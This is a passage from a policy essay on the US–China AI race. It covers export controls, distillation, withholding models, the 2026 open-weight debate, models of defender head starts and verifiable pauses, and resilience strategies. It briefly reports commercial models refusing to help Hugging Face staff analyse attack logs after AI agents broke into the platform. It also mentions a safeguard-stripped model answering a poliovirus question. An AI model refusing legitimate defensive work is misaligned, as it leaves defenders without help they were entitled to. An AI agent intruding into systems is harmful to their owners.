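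| Leader a fifth slower | Withholding models, which costs revenue | 5 | 6.9 |
| Follower's own research halved | Chip export controls | 8 | 16.1 |
| Diffusion halved | Weight security, curbs on distillation | 12 | 18.3 |
| Diffusion doubled | Open release or sharing by the leader | 3 | 4.6 |

Real measures often do more than one of these things. For example, chip controls also slow diffusion, and strict security slows the leader a little because its own researchers have to work around it.

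#### Chip export controls

If chip controls halved the follower's own research, they would add only two months to the lag but seven to the catch-up time. The controls could therefore look useless when judged by the lag, the figure people usually quote, and still matter a great deal if the leader wanted to stop.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a shortage of chips restricts how many people can use a Chinese model more than how good the model is. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that they did not stop DeepSeek from releasing highly competitive models. According to a report cited in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), Moonshot said demand for Kimi K3 was pushing its chips to the limit.

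The US government has not tested strict export controls. In January 2026 it replaced its presumption against selling China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 with case-by-case review, and some smugglers of Nvidia chips went unpunished. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that well-chosen controls delay China and give the United States time to deploy its own AI faster. Just Security, an American law and policy site, replies that controls may gain time but can no longer determine who leads. Both claims can be true, and the two sources mainly disagree about whether the extra time is worth having.

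#### Security and curbs on distillation

Better security for model weights would reduce diffusion through theft, but outsiders cannot measure the effect because they don't know how much theft has occurred. Curbs on distillation are easier to observe. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October. One stops users from editing the conversation history, a trick that can help them extract the model's reasoning. It is too early to see any effect on Chinese models.

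The US government has mostly relied on threats. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, but by 20 November it had taken no punitive action against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

#### Withholding the best models

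The United States briefly tried compulsory withholding in the summer of 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

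The public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days before the order, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. If the American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of Fable's output, Moonshot had less than three weeks of public access to collect that output. Either a few weeks are enough for useful distillation, or the agencies overstated how much Fable's output contributed to Kimi K3. In both cases, withholding the model for 18 days did little to hold Moonshot back, and Anthropic's customers could not use the product during that time.

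### The debate over open models in 2026

Kimi K3 also started an argument in Washington about whether to restrict open-weight models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) lists the options the administration was reportedly considering: putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which restricts trade with organisations the government regards as security risks, or making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

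On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, published a joint statement against premature restrictions on open-weight models. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks", since nobody can recall a model's weights once they are released and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips used to run them.

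The government then moved away from a ban. In August it presented companies with a plan for voluntary safety reviews that exempted open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). By September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it", in Mozilla's words. In November officials were discussing a milder measure that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

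MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, opposes both a general ban on open-weight models and exempting them from review. He illustrates the danger with a researcher who asked a Chinese open model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, though the anecdote doesn't show whether the instructions would have worked. MacCarthy wants reviewers to be able to ban particular models that fail review. A determined criminal could still find a copy, but most people download models from a few websites and run them on large cloud services, which American law can reach. Foreign servers are harder to reach, so MacCarthy thinks such a ban would need China's cooperation.

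A ban on Chinese models in the United States would hardly change the American lead over China. The Chinese laboratories might lose some revenue, but they would keep their models and go on learning from American ones. Open release by the leader could shorten the lead by helping the follower, and it might also slow the leader. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) quotes a critic who calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in the frontier. The article rejects this as a misunderstanding of how markets create value, but neither it nor the critic measures the effect.

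One state's lead over another is separate from the delay before a capability reaches everyone, so policy can try to change one without the other. Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its own most advanced models. If it imposed them, criminals would wait longer for a strong open model, but China would be no further behind the United States. This would reduce the risk of misuse without giving Beijing more reason to fear an American lead.

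### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding an AI model delays only those who cannot get something similar elsewhere. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models this effect for three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as intelligence agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, distil it or use a foreign substitute. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteers who maintain software, often have fewer ways to get a similar model. Opportunistic attackers depend almost entirely on what anyone can download.

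Each of the first two groups finds a substitute at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. After *t* years of withholding, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). This is also the average share of the capability that an immediate release would have added. With Commey's illustrative rates, and assuming the model is equally useful to everyone, the position after one year would be as follows.

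| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Has one anyway after a year | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | very long | almost none | almost 100% |

Withholding the model therefore delays defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, but it delays opportunistic attackers most of all. Whether it does more good than harm depends on how much damage those attackers would do and how much protection the defenders would provide. Under different assumptions about how quickly each group catches up, withholding can delay sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries need five years on average and defenders need eight months, release would add 3.7 times as much capability to the adversaries as to the defenders.

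In July 2026, a form of withholding hindered defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on the company's own servers. This is only one case, and Hugging Face recommended keeping safeguards on commercial models and having a vetted open model in reserve.

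#### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it to everyone later. Anthropic did the first part with Mythos Preview. The head start is useful only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at an average rate of μ a year and the private period lasts τ years, the chance of this is

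μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is now the adversaries' rate. Suppose adversaries need six months on average and the private period lasts six months. Defenders who need three months on average succeed 63% of the time, while defenders who need a year succeed only 26% of the time. Doubling the private period to a year raises the second figure only to 32%, because by then most adversaries have found another way. Shorter leads therefore make speed more valuable to defenders and long private periods less so.

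Commey used a model to compare four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, a head start for defenders in 31%, permanently restricted access in 18% and open release with few restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities. With narrower or wider ranges for the assumptions, the share for restricted access varied from 8% to 32%. Nobody has measured the rates the answer depends on, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for choosing a policy.

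It also leaves out how a rival government would react to a release or a refusal. An open release does little to reassure a state that would soon have the capability anyway. It mostly helps people who have no other access, although some small attackers would lack the equipment to use the largest models. Moonshot, for example, recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised chips.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

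People who want democracies to have a long lead often argue that it would let the leader slow down without losing. A country with a year's lead could stop to investigate a worrying result, which a company only a week ahead of its rivals cannot do.

Safety research done during the 12 months before a rival catches a halted leader would keep its value, because it would make every later AI model less dangerous. Gan's model assumes that a year of such research cuts the risk at each later stage by about 64%, and that a 12-month pause at the start of a takeoff cuts the overall chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. These figures aren't evidence that safety research would work so well, because Gan chose the rate of learning to reproduce a judgement by AI Futures Project.

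A leader can use the same lead only once. After the 12 months, its rival has caught up, and the leader has no lead left to help it deal with the remaining danger. The timing of the slowdown also matters. Gan finds that some rules that make the leader's own AI safer can increase the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. These rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the takeoff, when models are most dangerous, so the follower reaches the same level at about the same time. In this scenario, the follower also learns about safety only half as fast.

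The leading American laboratories are often only weeks apart, so a national lead does not by itself give any of them time to slow down. They would have to agree to slow down together, or the government would have to make them. A longer lead might also weaken their will to slow down by making the prize larger, although a leader that is far ahead has less to gain from cutting corners. The case for a long lead is therefore much stronger with a binding plan for using the time.

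### Restraint that both sides can check

Others would rather have the United States and China slow down together, so that neither has to use up its lead. Under Plan A, a proposal from AI Futures Project, the two countries would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and training would take place only in audited clusters.

Gan models how long such a pause could last. Each country pays for monitoring and can restart if it catches the other cheating. Both sides keep accumulating chips during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a follower that cheats could catch up. After 18.9 months, the follower could catch up in about seven months, and enough monitoring to deter it would cost more than the agreement is worth. The agreement could last 25.5 months if both sides also did verified safety research, and 31.8 months if monitoring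 cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement would fail from the start. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need either limits on the number of chips or much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes.

In the model, rivals who are closer together also find it harder to keep an agreement. Deterring a follower with as much computing power as the leader would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the follower could catch up much sooner. Chip controls could therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, even though they make the rivalry worse. However, the follower would have to accept a pause that kept it in second place. Gan assumes the lower risk of catastrophe makes this worthwhile, but a real government might refuse.

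Gan counts the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets inspectors might learn. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think those secrets are the main obstacle. Civilian and military AI are often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to both a country's economy and its armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel and require military AI to use different hardware or visible markers, so that outsiders can tell it apart from civilian AI.

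### Resilience, whoever leads

A country can also try to make a rival's lead less useful. Frelinger and Mueller proposed a strategy for doing this, called "AGI Rideout", for RAND. It was inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry hard to cripple and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI as they appeared. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep options open afterwards, whoever gets there first.

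The timing model of attack and defence shows why faster defence could help. In its example of a military network, the leader's attack was ready two months before the follower's defence. If the follower could prepare that defence in one month instead of four, the defence would be ready a month before the attack, and the attack would fail. Shortening the lead by three months would have the same effect, but better defence doesn't require anyone to give capabilities away. Many of the same precautions also protect hospitals and power companies from criminals.

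Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI programme, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so the main dangers are separate accidents and attacks rather than a sudden bid for dominance. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds an economic reason for resilience. Long-run success depends on the benefit of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles failures well could overtake one that builds better models.

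Mueller concedes in the collection that a country has to pay for most resilience measures in advance, and that an attacker can target whatever remains unprotected. Private companies may also resist measures that make them less efficient. Protection against a rival's attack does little if the country's own developer loses control of its AI. The Rideout strategy is also not meant to slow development, so it suits people who worry mostly about war better than those who worry mostly about uncontrollable AI. In a very fast takeoff, new kinds of attack might appear faster than anyone could prepare for them.

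### Can a lead be made reassuring?

The leader could try to make its lead less threatening by promising to share the benefits or limit how it uses its AI. Mueller suggests joint development, exchanges of technology and enough openness to ease suspicions. Even a project shared only among American allies might reassure Beijing a little, if Beijing thought the allies would restrain Washington.

Mueller also explains why this is difficult. Rivals judge a state more by its actions than by its words, and they notice whatever confirms their suspicions. Some goals also conflict, since sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but gives it more power to attack. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour.

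Access to a model on the leader's own servers fits that description, since the leader can keep providing it and can withdraw it if the recipient misbehaves. But the leader can also withdraw it for any other reason. In June 2026 the United States caused both allies and rivals to lose access to Anthropic's best models overnight. Sharma notes that it had also limited developing countries' access to computing power in January 2025, then dropped the rule by May. After these two episodes, other governments would be unwise to depend on an American promise of access.

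Giving away a model's weights would be more convincing, because the leader couldn't take them back. But the leader then couldn't stop a recipient from passing them on or removing their safeguards. The leader could instead share the model's products, such as new medicines and software fixes. A country could keep a medicine's formula whatever happened later, and a criminal would gain little from it. A promise to share such products would be easier to believe if the leader had already started. But a rival still wouldn't know what the leader's armed forces were doing with the model.
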